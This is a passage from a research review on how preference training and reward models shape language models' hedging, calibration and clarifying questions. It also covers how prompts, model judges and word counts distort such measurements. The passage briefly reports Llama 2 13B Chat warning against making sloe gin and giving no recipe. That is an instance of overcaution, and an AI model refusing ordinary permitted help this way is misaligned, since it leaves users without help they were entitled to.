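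In the same study, nine chat and instruction-following models from 2023 answered multiple-choice questions. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of their answers contained any marker of confidence. When Zhou and colleagues varied the prompts to draw out reasoning or statements of certainty, 20% of answers contained strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", and 14% contained weakeners. Answers with strengtheners were correct 53% of the time and answers with weakeners 32% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The markers therefore carried some information, but the models were overconfident when they used strengtheners.

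Leng and colleagues compared better-matched models. They asked two SFT models and their preference-trained successors, one trained with PPO and one with DPO, to answer common-sense questions and state their confidence from 0 to 10. The SFT models' scores spread across the scale, while their successors' clustered near the top. In the team's own training runs on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, standard PPO generally improved accuracy but made calibration worse than in the SFT model. They measured calibration partly by expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bands by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands.

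These runs are the clearest evidence that preference training itself can make a model overstate its confidence, but how it does so is less clear. The prompts in the standard PPO runs did not ask for confidence scores, so the reward model's bias toward high scores had little opportunity to affect training. The models may have learned to sound more confident in general, which then affected the scores they gave when asked.

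Leng and colleagues also showed that a different reward can reduce the problem. In one method, they trained the reward model further, so that high confidence raised the score of a chosen answer and lowered the score of a rejected one. With Llama 3 8B, on a set of school mathematics problems, this cut calibration error by 6.44 points relative to standard PPO and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. In another method they left the reward model alone and adjusted the reward during PPO:

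adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − running average of r) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above the running average gains 0.8 for stating 90% confidence and loses 0.8 for stating 10%. For an answer one point below the average, the signs reverse. The method uses the reward as a stand-in for correctness, so it can work only as well as the reward model separates good answers from bad. Still, the improvement means that overconfidence results from particular rewards, and DeVilling goes too far in treating it as built into RLHF.

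Another well-known result concerns probabilities instead of words. The probability a model gives to each letter in a multiple-choice question can serve as its confidence in that answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plotted this confidence against accuracy before and after post-training, the stage that included RLHF. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration, while base models are reasonably well calibrated on such questions. Lost knowledge is unlikely to be the cause, because OpenAI also found that the base and RLHF versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions.

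Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found the same pattern for free-text answers. They asked a model the same question many times, grouped the answers by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Across several families of models and four datasets, base models that answered directly were well calibrated by this measure, but instruction-tuned models were not reliably so. Base models also lost calibration when they reasoned step by step before answering.

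They attribute the base models' calibration to the training objective. If a base model is 70% confident on a group of questions but only 60% accurate, it could improve its predictions by giving those answers less probability, and next-token training should find such an easy improvement. Preference training has no similar pressure. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer 70% of the time, that answer is right on 70% of such questions, and it earns 0.2 more reward than the alternatives whether or not it is right. With β at 0.1, training raises the favourite's share to about 95%, while its accuracy stays at 70%.

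But, as DeVilling points out, a model's wording need not match its probabilities, so a model that is overconfident in this sense may hedge a lot or not at all. It could give the same wrong answer every time and begin it with "I may be mistaken". The results on probabilities support the claim that RLHF makes models overconfident, but they don't show whether it removes weakeners.

Preference training is also not the only suspected cause. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* attributes part of the problem to the conversational format, because instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it. It also points to benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.

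### Current reward models

Most of these results come from models that developers have long since replaced. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether the bias persists in newer reward models. They compared four recent models, one of which led a standard ranking, with the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. The questions came from four benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

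For each question they compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X", for both correct and incorrect answers. They argued that a reward model capable of the task should rank the four versions like this:

correct and plain ≥ correct and hedged ≥ incorrect and hedged ≥ incorrect and plain

A weakener should lower a correct answer's score and raise an incorrect one's. The reward models did lower the scores of correct answers, but they mostly failed to raise those of incorrect ones. On a general-knowledge benchmark, the top-ranked reward model scored the hedged version of an incorrect answer above the plain version only 2.4% of the time. The one exception among the 20 combinations of reward model and benchmark was the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) model on a set of questions with plausible wrong options, where it scored the hedged version of an incorrect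 answer higher 63% of the time.

The penalty often outweighed correctness. When only the correct answer contained the weakener, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The first column of figures in the table shows the average over the four benchmarks, and guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Scores a hedged correct answer above a plain incorrect one | Accuracy lost because of the weakener | Accuracy lost after the correction |
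|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (older) | 40% | 9.4 points | −3.6 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 28% | 30.6 points | −1.5 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 53% | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 52% | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Skywork, Llama 8B (top-ranked) | 46% | 27.1 points | 0.8 points |

The OpenAssistant model has the smallest penalty, although it gave weakeners low scores in the earlier test. It had little accuracy to lose, because it was close to guessing even when both answers were plain. But on questions where it ranked the plain answers correctly, it also favoured the plain version of the correct answer only 64% to 79% of the time, depending on the benchmark, rather than the 99.7% that the earlier scores would predict. The large gap that Zhou and colleagues measured seems to come as much from their test format as from the reward model.

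The last column of the table shows the effect of a correction that Fein and colleagues applied inside the reward models. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the whole answer as a long list of numbers, or vector, h. They averaged these vectors over hedged answers and over plain answers, with the same questions and content in both groups. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction p that stands for the weakener. They then removed that component from every answer:

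corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The term p · h measures how far the answer's vector points in the direction of the weakener. The correction stops the score from depending on that component and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

Removing this one direction nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy. (The negative figures mean that the reward model did slightly better with the weakener than without.) The removal also revealed some ability, previously hidden by the penalty, to distinguish questions a reward model had ranked correctly from those it had ranked wrongly. On questions where it had ranked the plain answers correctly, it still favoured the plain version of the correct answer 55% to 77% of the time. On questions it had ranked wrongly, it now usually favoured the hedged version, though two of the Skywork models did not on mathematics problems. Average accuracy on a general test of reward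 models stayed at 70.1%.

This suggests that the penalty is mostly a reaction to wording and doesn't depend much on whether the answer is right. The results for statements of confidence were mixed. Fein and colleagues also appended low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and measured how well the level each reward model favoured tracked its own accuracy on the question. Removing the matching directions raised the rank correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the top-ranked one. The second model's response to stated confidence evidently carried useful information, which was lost when that response was completely removed.

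Fein and colleagues did not train language models with these rewards, so their results show that current reward models can penalize weakeners, but not how much this changes a finished assistant.

### Short answers and stock phrases

Nearly all the evidence on reward models comes from adding a stock phrase or a confidence score to an existing answer. In the main test by Fein and colleagues, the hedging phrase can be longer than the answer itself. In a 400-word reply about headaches, a single "I'm not sure" might hardly affect the score, because the replies being compared would also differ in content, length and tone.

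They ran one check on more ordinary answers. On the general test, they collected 257 cases in which the correction changed which answer a reward model scored highest, and had GPT-5.1 rate the uncertainty expressed in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers favoured after the correction averaged 3.29, against 2.40 for those favoured before it, so the penalty is not limited to the stock phrase. But the comparison covers only the cases in which the winner changed, and does not show how much the penalty matters in typical long answers. Puri and Prakash found almost no link between hedge words and reward in their advice answers before the politeness training, which suggests that it may matter little there.

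The stock phrase is also only one kind of hedge. "I'm not entirely sure" is about the writer, "Sleep loss may impair memory" is about the evidence, and "High in the mountains it takes longer" is a caveat. A penalty for the first is only weak evidence of how the other two are treated.

In an early study, Hosking and colleagues asked Llama 2 13B Chat, a preference-trained model, how to make sloe gin, with no instruction about tone. It warned that home production might be illegal and that some recipes might contain toxic ingredients, advised against trying without proper knowledge and equipment, and gave no recipe in the printed extract. Yet Hosking and colleagues also present this model as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because raters found it more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. Both observations may be correct, since a warning can be very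 assertive, but neither isolates the effect of RLHF. The models compared were built on different base models, and the default prompt for Llama 2 included instructions to be safe and avoid harmful content, which could account for the warnings.

The ideal ranking also assumes that each question has a correct answer. A contested moral question may have no plain correct answer to rank first, and an answer that sets out several positions need not contain a weakener. An ambiguous request may also have no such answer, and the best reply may be a question. We therefore cannot learn from these experiments whether preference training encourages pluralist framing or clarifying questions.

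### Why doubt and vagueness can get opposite scores

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models scored vague answers leniently, while Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalised open doubt. These findings can both hold, because a reward model may treat vagueness differently from weakeners. The uncertainty direction comes from pairs of answers with identical content, so it mainly captures the phrase expressing doubt. A broad, confident overview with eight headings contains no such phrase, so it may lose no reward along that direction, and it can gain reward for looking thorough.

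Raters could also produce this combination. A rater who dislikes both vagueness and open doubt will punish open doubt more reliably, because vagueness in an unfamiliar field is harder to notice than "I'm not sure".

As an example of what training would then do, suppose that a weakener lowers the reward by 0.3 points, vagueness raises it by 0.1, the two effects add up, and β is 0.1.

| Type of answer | Reward | Share before training | Share after training |
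|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, no weakener | 0 | 50% | 47% |
| Specific, with weakener | −0.3 | 20% | 1% |
| Vague, no weakener | +0.1 | 20% | 51% |
| Vague, with weakener | −0.2 | 10% | 1% |

A researcher who counts weakeners would report that hedging fell from 30% of answers to about 2%, while one who measures vagueness would report a rise from 30% to about 52%. The trained model has also almost stopped making specific claims with an honest note of doubt, which are often the most useful answers under uncertainty.

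The sizes of these rewards are invented, and the assumption that they add up may be wrong. A weakener might lower the reward less in a vague answer, which has no definite claim to weaken, or more, because the answer then offers neither content nor confidence. Bharadwaj and colleagues varied vagueness, and Fein and colleagues varied weakeners. To find out how the two interact, someone would have to write specific and vague versions of the same answers, each with and without weakeners, match all four for length and layout, and score them with the same reward models.

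## The view that the pattern comes from how answers are measured

Researchers can disagree about what preference training does because they count different forms of hedging. They can also disagree when they count the same form, because a hedging score depends on the prompt, the judge, the rule for spotting hedges and what the judge knows about the user. On this view, much of the reported hedging, and much of its reported absence, is an evaluation artefact, meaning that it comes from the test and not from the models.

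Not every flaw in a test produces an artefact. When researchers compare a trained model with its SFT model,

measured change in hedging = real change + (error for the trained model − error for the SFT model)

If a judge adds half a point to every score, both models shift equally and the error cancels when they are compared. An error does not cancel if it depends on something else that training changes, such as answer length or how closely the model follows instructions. Even a constant error affects claims about a single model, such as the complaint that an assistant hedges too much.

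### Prompt wording

*Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a paper posted on the forum LessWrong, reports an experiment on how the wording of a prompt affects hedging. The author wrote 50 factual questions, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and 50 subjective ones, such as whether remote work is better than office work. Three small models answered each question under three wordings, giving 900 responses. The first wording invited the model to share any caveats or nuances it thought important. The second was the question alone. The third added "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o-mini then scored each response from 0 (no hedging) to 4 (avoids commitment). The table shows the mean scores. The columns for individual models combine both types of question.

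| Wording | Subjective questions | Factual questions | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caveats invited | 2.38 | 0.81 | 1.26 | 1.99 | 1.53 |
| Question alone | 1.59 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Straight answer demanded | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

On subjective questions, the same models can appear to hedge heavily or hardly at all, depending on how the prompt is worded. The wording also affects comparisons between models. The post describes Claude as hedging the most by a fairly wide margin, but most of that margin comes from the prompt that invited caveats. With that prompt, Claude scored 0.73 points above GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.09 with the question alone and 0.13 with the prompt that demanded a straight answer. The two smaller gaps could easily be due to chance.

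The prompt could also change the result of a comparison between training stages. If preference training makes a model follow instructions more closely, the preference-trained model may hedge more than the SFT model when the prompt invites caveats and less when the prompt forbids them. Two researchers using different prompts could then report opposite effects of training from the same pair of models. The experiment had no SFT models, so it can't show whether this happens, and the post's suggestion that RLHF is partly responsible for the default level of hedging is a conjecture.

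This is the author's first paper, and each model answered each prompt only once. GPT-4o-mini was the only judge, and a third of the responses it graded were its own. A person who rescored 100 responses gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini 67% of the time and came within one point 92% of the time. Agreement was probably lower on the subjective questions, because many factual answers contained no hedging and were easy to agree on. Still, scoring errors of this kind are unlikely to account for a drop of almost two points.

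A more serious problem is that the demand for a straight answer explicitly bans qualifiers, so the low scores may show only that models follow an instruction not to hedge. But prompts in other studies also contain instructions that could affect hedging. Bakhshi's prompts included instructions to engage with uncertainty, and Llama 2's default prompt included instructions to be safe, so the hedging measured under those prompts partly reflects compliance too.

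The requested answer format also affects how often models give a verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. When the prompt asked for an explanation and then a verdict from a fixed list, 0.2% of responses gave no verdict. When the instructions were in the system message, a separate text developers use to set a model's task, the figure was 2.0%. When the models received only the post, it was 21.0%.

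The last figure is probably too high. A language model sorted the free-form replies into verdicts, and in a check of 59 replies it classified 40% as having no verdict, while two people classified 15% to 19% that way. If it overcounted by the same factor throughout, the true figure would be about 8% to 10%, still several times the figure for either structured format. The category's meaning also changed, from posts that lacked necessary details on the fixed list to advice that blamed nobody in the free-form replies. The structured prompts had no label for giving advice instead of a verdict.

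However, an open format does not always produce more hedging. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) studied contested questions, each with two defensible positions. In a preliminary test, they asked GPT-4o for open-ended responses without mentioning a neutral option, and it often chose one of the two positions. It was more likely to stay neutral when the prompt offered that option, so they included it in all their main tests. Their neutrality rates therefore describe models that were told they could stay neutral.

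### Model judges and expressions of doubt

Researchers often use a language model to judge answers because it is cheaper than using people. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether expressions of certainty or uncertainty influence such judges. In one part, the judge is given a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and has to decide whether the model's answer is correct. The researchers had GPT-4o add phrases expressing doubt or confidence to copies of each answer, and people then checked and refined the wording. The added phrase doesn't change the claim, so the verdict should stay the same.

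The table shows how five judges graded 1,000 answers by GPT-4, of which 844 were correct.

| Judge | Correct answers marked correct: plain | With weakener | Incorrect answers marked incorrect: plain | With weakener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
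| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

Four of the five judges were more likely to mark an answer wrong if it contained a weakener, whether or not the answer was correct. The fifth, GPT-4 Turbo, was slightly more likely to accept an answer that contained one. Strengtheners usually had a smaller effect.

These figures imply that, with GPT-4o as the judge, GPT-4's measured accuracy would be 81% for the plain answers and 64% for the same answers with weakeners. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, it would fall from 88% to 42%. If training only removed a model's weakeners, the model could therefore appear to have become much more accurate.

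The bias can also make hedges look warranted when they are not. A natural way to test a model's hedging is to check whether its hedged answers are wrong more often than its plain ones. If the judge marks answers wrong because they are hedged, the model will pass that test even if it hedges at random.

In the second part of EMBER, the judge chooses between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction. GPT-4 Turbo chose the correct response 92.9% of the time when both were plain, but 86.3% of the time when only the correct one contained a weakener, so its tolerance of weakeners did not extend to comparisons. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3%, and Llama 3 8B's from 77.0% to 46.8%, slightly worse than guessing.

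The bias was strong enough to reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's responses beat those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, in 58.6% of comparisons. That share fell to 22.8% after the researchers added weakeners to GPT-4o's responses.

People were much better at ignoring the phrases. Nine people, three for each version, graded 100 of the question-answering items. They were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers, 87.3% with strengtheners and 87.0% with weakeners. A sample this small could miss a penalty of a few points, but not one as large as GPT-4o's. However, these people had the reference answer. Raters who compare two answers for preference training often don't, and they may rely more on tone when they can't check the content, so the result doesn't show that those raters are unaffected by expressions of doubt.

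The five judges date from 2023 and 2024, and the size of the bias may differ in later ones. It varied widely even among these five, so two research teams could disagree about a model just because they used different judges.

### The same model as writer and as judge

A model can also look balanced in one role and opinionated in another. Radharapu and colleagues tested five models as writers and as judges on questions such as "Are there parallel universes?" A model writing an answer counted as neutral if it called the matter debatable or accepted both positions. When judging, it read two answers of up to 100 words, one for each position, and counted as neutral if it declared a tie or, in another version, gave both the same score out of ten.

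When all five models compared the two answers side by side, the share of neutral outcomes fell by 72 to 96 percentage points on matters of taste, controversial questions and unsolved scientific problems. With separate scores, the share fell by less, and on one set of ambiguous reasoning problems it rose for four of the five models.

The neutral answers need not conceal a firm opinion, although Radharapu and colleagues write of a "facade of neutrality". One measure records whether a model calls a question debatable, and the other records whether it judges two pieces of writing on that question to be equally good. A teacher can consistently think that a question is open and that one of two essays on it is better. The researchers prompted the judges to consider helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and their own reading of the transcripts suggests that the judges responded mainly to the quality of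 the reasoning and presentation.

Separate scores can also be identical for reasons other than a neutral view. When the researchers replaced the full answers with a bare "yes" and "no", GPT-4o gave both very low scores because there was little in either to grade, and this counted as extreme neutrality.

The study still shows that neutrality in one role poorly predicts neutrality in another. It does not show whether a model judge prefers balanced answers to one-sided ones, because neither answer in any pair was balanced.

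### Word lists

Some researchers count hedge words instead of using judges. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva count them in the explanations that accompany the models' verdicts, and they publish their word list and matching rules. Their hedge words are "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear" and "uncertain", plus any word that begins with "seem" or "appear". The program ignores capitalization and does not count a hedge word if a negation such as "not" appears in the three words before it. These rules give the following counts for some made-up sentences.

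| Sentence | Hedges counted | Does the writer express doubt? |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep loss may impair memory. | 1 | Yes |
| You may retake the test on Friday. | 1 | No, this is permission |
| Your sister wrote, "Maybe I overreacted." | 1 | No, the doubt is the sister's |
| The lease ends in May. | 1 | No |
| The error appears on page 9. | 1 | No |
| It is not likely to rain. | 0 | Yes |
| I'm not entirely sure, but it's Canberra. | 0 | Yes |

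The last sentence in the table opens with the words that Fein and colleagues used to test reward models. It is the plainest admission of doubt in the table, but it contains no hedge by this word list. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their method handles such multiword phrases poorly and treats every use of an ambiguous word alike. Quotations were rare in their material, so they did not filter them out. An assistant that summarises emails or news reports would quote other people's doubts much more often.

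Adding more words to the list of hedges can make it less accurate. The researchers considered adding "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid", then read 200 randomly chosen uses and found no real hedges. About two-thirds were assertions such as "Your reaction is reasonable", and the rest were phrases like "It's reasonable to feel upset". These words appeared 0.16 to 0.43 times per 100 words, while the largest change in tone that the researchers measured when they reworded the dilemmas was 0.08 markers per 100 words. False hits would cancel out if they were equally common before and after the rewording, but even a modest difference in their frequency could have outweighed the effect under study.

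Differences in answer length cause another error. Suppose each sentence a model writes has a 5% chance of containing a hedge. A four-sentence answer then has a 19% chance of containing at least one hedge, and a twenty-sentence answer has a 64% chance. If preference training lengthened a model's answers from four sentences to twenty, a researcher who counted answers with any hedge would report that hedging had more than tripled, even though each sentence was no more likely to contain a hedge.

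Van Nuenen and Sachdeva avoid this by reporting markers per 100 words. The same adjustment removes much of the apparent effect in Puri and Prakash's politeness experiment, where the politer answers were also longer. But a rate can give too little weight to a hedge that covers a whole answer. Opening with "I may be wrong about all of this" adds only a quarter as much to the rate in a 400-word answer as in a 100-word one, although it qualifies everything that follows in both. A reference answer written in a different style from the model's can also distort the comparison, even if the counter works perfectly.

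### Missing context

Even a perfect count of hedges would not show whether each one was warranted, because that can depend on who is asking. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Is coffee good for you?" A caveat about blood pressure could be the most important sentence in the answer for a user with hypertension, but unnecessary for most other people. A judge who sees only the question has to guess who is asking.

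The researchers collected 1,881 queries of this kind from datasets used to test language models. To supply the missing context, they had language models write follow-up questions with possible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". Judges then compared answers from pairs of models. In one condition they saw only the query and the answers, and in another they also saw the context. The models wrote their answers without context in both conditions, so only the judges' information changed. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won; the rest were ties.

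| Pair of models | Model judges, no context | Model judges, with context | People, no context | People, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39–53 | 54–46 | 40–49 | 41–51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 47–47 | 45–55 | 59–38 | 46–36 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 55–39 | 47–53 | 39–54 | 37–50 |

The context reversed the model judges' preference in two pairs and broke a near tie in the third. It did not change which model the human judges preferred in any pair, but they judged only 100 queries per pair, so their percentages could be off by about ten points.

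The context also made the model judges agree with one another more, by about 8 to 11 percentage points. Agreement among people rose by 3 to 5 points, which could be chance. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that model judges may systematically check whether an answer meets each stated condition. If so, part of the extra agreement comes from giving every judge the same conditions to check. But with the context, both people and models cited style and other surface features less often as reasons for their choices.

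The study did not measure hedging, but its results suggest that judges who say an answer has too many caveats may be relying on unstated assumptions about the user. A judge who knows that the user has hypertension will value a caveat about blood pressure, while one who knows that the user is healthy may regard it as padding.

The choice of contexts can also introduce error. If every imagined user in a test has a medical condition but only one in five real users does, caveats will seem warranted far more often than they are. Language models generated the contexts in this study, and people who checked a sample considered about 76% of the follow-up questions important.

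### Reward scores on matched pairs

Measurement errors can explain why studies of similar models report very different amounts of hedging, but they cannot so easily explain the reward scores that Fein and colleagues obtained. The researchers wrote both versions of each answer themselves, so no prompt encouraged or discouraged hedging. They knew which version contained the weakener, so they needed neither a word list nor a judge to find it. Both versions made the same claim, so knowing more about the user would not have made one more accurate than the other. The short answers and the stock phrase limit how far the result generalises, but the lower score for the hedged version directly shows what the reward model rewards.

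The results from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* also matter for training. A judge biased against weakeners distorts the measurement when it grades a finished model. But if developers use the same judge to label preference pairs or supply the reward, the bias becomes part of the training, and any resulting loss of weakeners is a real change in the model.

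## Clarifying questions: what preference labels reward

Preference training should make models ask clarifying questions more often if raters reward caution, and less often if raters reward answers that sound complete. Which effect occurs seems to depend mainly on how much of the conversation a rater sees before choosing.

### Comparing a question with an answer

In ordinary preference collection, a rater reads the conversation so far and compares two candidates for the assistant's next message. If the user asked how long to boil an egg, one candidate might be "Seven minutes in boiling water" and the other "Do you want the yolk runny or firm?" The rater can judge the first immediately, but the value of the second depends on the user's reply and the answer that follows, which don't exist yet. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying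 Questions* that raters may therefore prefer complete answers, even presumptuous ones, and that this is why assistants seldom ask clarifying questions.

A scoring rule from Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, helps to show what such a rater misses. A correct final answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and each question costs 0.1. If a request has two equally likely meanings, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking and then answering correctly scores 0.9. If the request has only one meaning, answering at once scores 1 and asking first scores 0.9. More generally, let p be the chance that an immediate answer is right, and q the chance that an answer is right after the user has replied. Asking pays when

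2(q − p) > 0.1

or in other words when the question raises the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points. A rater who sees only the next message can estimate p and can see that a question costs the user time, but has to imagine q.

Raters may also fail to notice that there is anything to ask. Someone who likes runny yolks may read a cooking time for runny yolks as simply correct. If six raters in ten share the meaning that an answer assumes, that answer wins a majority vote, although it fails the other four. (Judges who lack context about the user face much the same problem when they grade finished models.)

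Still, raters can follow instructions to credit a good question, and experienced raters can imagine the rest of the conversation. The argument therefore needs evidence from actual labels and trained models.

### Model turns in place of human turns

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared models with people at the same points in the same conversations. The models are now several generations old, but few studies since have examined the questions models ask before and after preference training.

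They took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they had a model write its own, given the conversation up to that point and a short instruction such as to play a therapist. GPT-4 then labelled each human and model message as a clarifying question, a follow-up question (which asks for more about something already understood), an acknowledgement such as "I see", or none of these. In the emotional support conversations, human supporters asked a clarifying question in 3.05% of their turns and GPT-3.5 never did. In the English lessons, human teachers asked one in 3.77% of their turns and GPT-3.5 in 0.57%.

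Counting questions does not show whether a model asks at the right moments, so Shaikh and colleagues also used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely the model and the person matched in when they asked, across the same points in the conversation. A model that asked constantly would ask questions at a high rate but have a kappa near zero.

To find out which stage of training mattered, they first trained Mistral 7B, an open model, on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and saved ten versions along the way. Agreement with the human supporters showed no trend during SFT. They then took the version with the highest agreement and trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs with synthetic labels, again saving ten versions. Agreement on clarifying questions fell as DPO continued, with a correlation of −0.78 between training steps and kappa, the measure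 of agreement. The correlations were −0.70 for follow-up questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements.

These correlations show how steadily agreement fell, but not by how much. The table gives the results for emotional support. The human agreement figures come from a separate comparison between people.

| | People | SFT model | DPO model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a clarifying question | 3.05% | 0.47% | 0.93% |
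| Agreement on clarifying questions (kappa) | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Turns with a follow-up question | 27.87% | 20.03% | 15.99% |
| Agreement on follow-up questions (kappa) | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Turns with an acknowledgement | 12.89% | 12.08% | 19.11% |
| Agreement on acknowledgements (kappa) | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

The DPO model asked slightly more clarifying questions than the SFT model but agreed slightly less with people about when to ask them. Neither difference is strong evidence by itself. The sample contains at most about 1,100 supporter turns, so the two rates correspond to no more than about five and ten questions, and the confidence intervals overlap widely for both rate and agreement. The comparison also uses the SFT version with the highest agreement, so part of its lead was probably luck. The correlation is better evidence, because choosing that version would not by itself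 cause a steady decline across the later ones.

The results for acknowledgements show more clearly that higher frequency doesn't imply better agreement with people. The DPO model used many more acknowledgements than the SFT model did, but agreed less with people about when to use them. Prompting had a similar effect on follow-up questions. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to clarify when necessary and to ask follow-up questions, its rate of follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42% of turns, well above the human rate, but agreement with people remained poor. It asked clarifying questions in only about 1% of turns, and these matched the human ones no better than chance.

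The study therefore does not show that DPO made Mistral ask fewer clarifying questions, though its abstract can give that impression because it describes a reduction in all such acts taken together. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) cite the study in *STaR-GATE* when they say that RLHF likely inhibits this kind of dialogue. The results support a claim about fit and a modest fall in follow-up questions.

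Shaikh and colleagues found similar declines in Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on feedback from real people. After PPO, the three kinds of message became 7.0% less frequent on average, and agreement fell by 39.0%. After DPO, they became 12.1% less frequent, and agreement fell by 42.5%. So agreement can fall with human labels as well as synthetic ones. But these averages combine clarifying questions with the two more common kinds of message, so clarifying questions may have had little influence on them.

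### Questions in the preference data

The labels show more directly what the training rewarded. In UltraFeedback, 13.77% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the dispreferred ones. If the answers differed in no other way, the Bradley-Terry formula would imply that including a question lowered the reward by about 0.29, or by more if both answers in some pairs contained one. With β at 0.1, that difference would reduce the share of a model's answers that contain a question from 5% to about 0.3%.

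Mistral's follow-up questions fell by only a fifth, far less than this calculation suggests. The mismatch is not surprising, because real training stops well short of the ideal endpoint and a model playing a therapist is in a different situation from one answering UltraFeedback's prompts. The count also includes every kind of question, so "Would you like me to explain further?" at the end of a complete answer counts the same as "Which city do you mean?" asked instead of answering. A dislike of chatty endings could produce the whole gap, in which case we could not learn from the labels how raters treat a question that the answer depends on.

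### Labels assigned after the next exchange

If raters judge clarifying questions too early, having them judge later might help. Zhang, Knox and Choi tested this with simulated users and short factual questions, many of which had several correct answers depending on what the user meant.

Suppose four users ask "Who won the 2022 World Cup?" Two of them mean men's football (Argentina), one means women's cricket (Australia), and one means men's Twenty20 cricket (England). In their procedure, the language model proposes a direct answer and several clarifying questions. The direct answer "Argentina" is right for two of the four users, so it scores 0.5. For each clarifying question, a simulated user who knows the expected answer replies, and a model then answers using that reply. "Which sport?" gets both football fans the right answer but leaves the model guessing between two cricket tournaments.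 If it guesses Australia, the question scores 0.75. "Which sport, and was it the men's or the women's tournament?" scores 1.

The scores then determine which response counts as chosen in each preference pair, and DPO proceeds as usual. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer is chosen, so training would have favoured "Argentina" if all four users had meant football.

They trained three small models this way and tested them on 1,960 questions. Their main measure, F1, combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the reference answers that the model finds, and ranges from 0 to 100. Some models had to ask a clarifying question every time, while others could choose whether to ask.

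| Model and labels | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks, SFT only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, DPO with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, DPO with later-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Free to choose, SFT only | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Free to choose, DPO with later-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The ordinary reward model was trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. Training on its rankings made little consistent difference, while training on later-turn labels did better than this by about 4 to 6 points. Every model in this comparison had to ask a question, so the comparison only tests which question a model asks. It shows that a reward model trained on single replies ranks clarifying questions poorly, but not that it scores direct answers higher.

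Among the models that were free to choose whether to ask, the SFT versions asked on 12% (Llama 2), 40% (Llama 3) and 43% (Gemma) of the test questions. After DPO with later-turn labels, they asked on 56%, 57% and 61%. All three models asked more after preference training even though ties went to the direct answer, so DPO does not inherently suppress questions.

Measured against human judgments of ambiguity, these models still did not ask at the right times. The Llama 2 version's decisions matched those judgments 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. It did better on a test of whether it answered directly when the question was clear and its own answer would have been right (61.9%, against 55.4% at random). Zhang, Knox and Choi argue that asking about an ambiguity is pointless if the model cannot use the reply.

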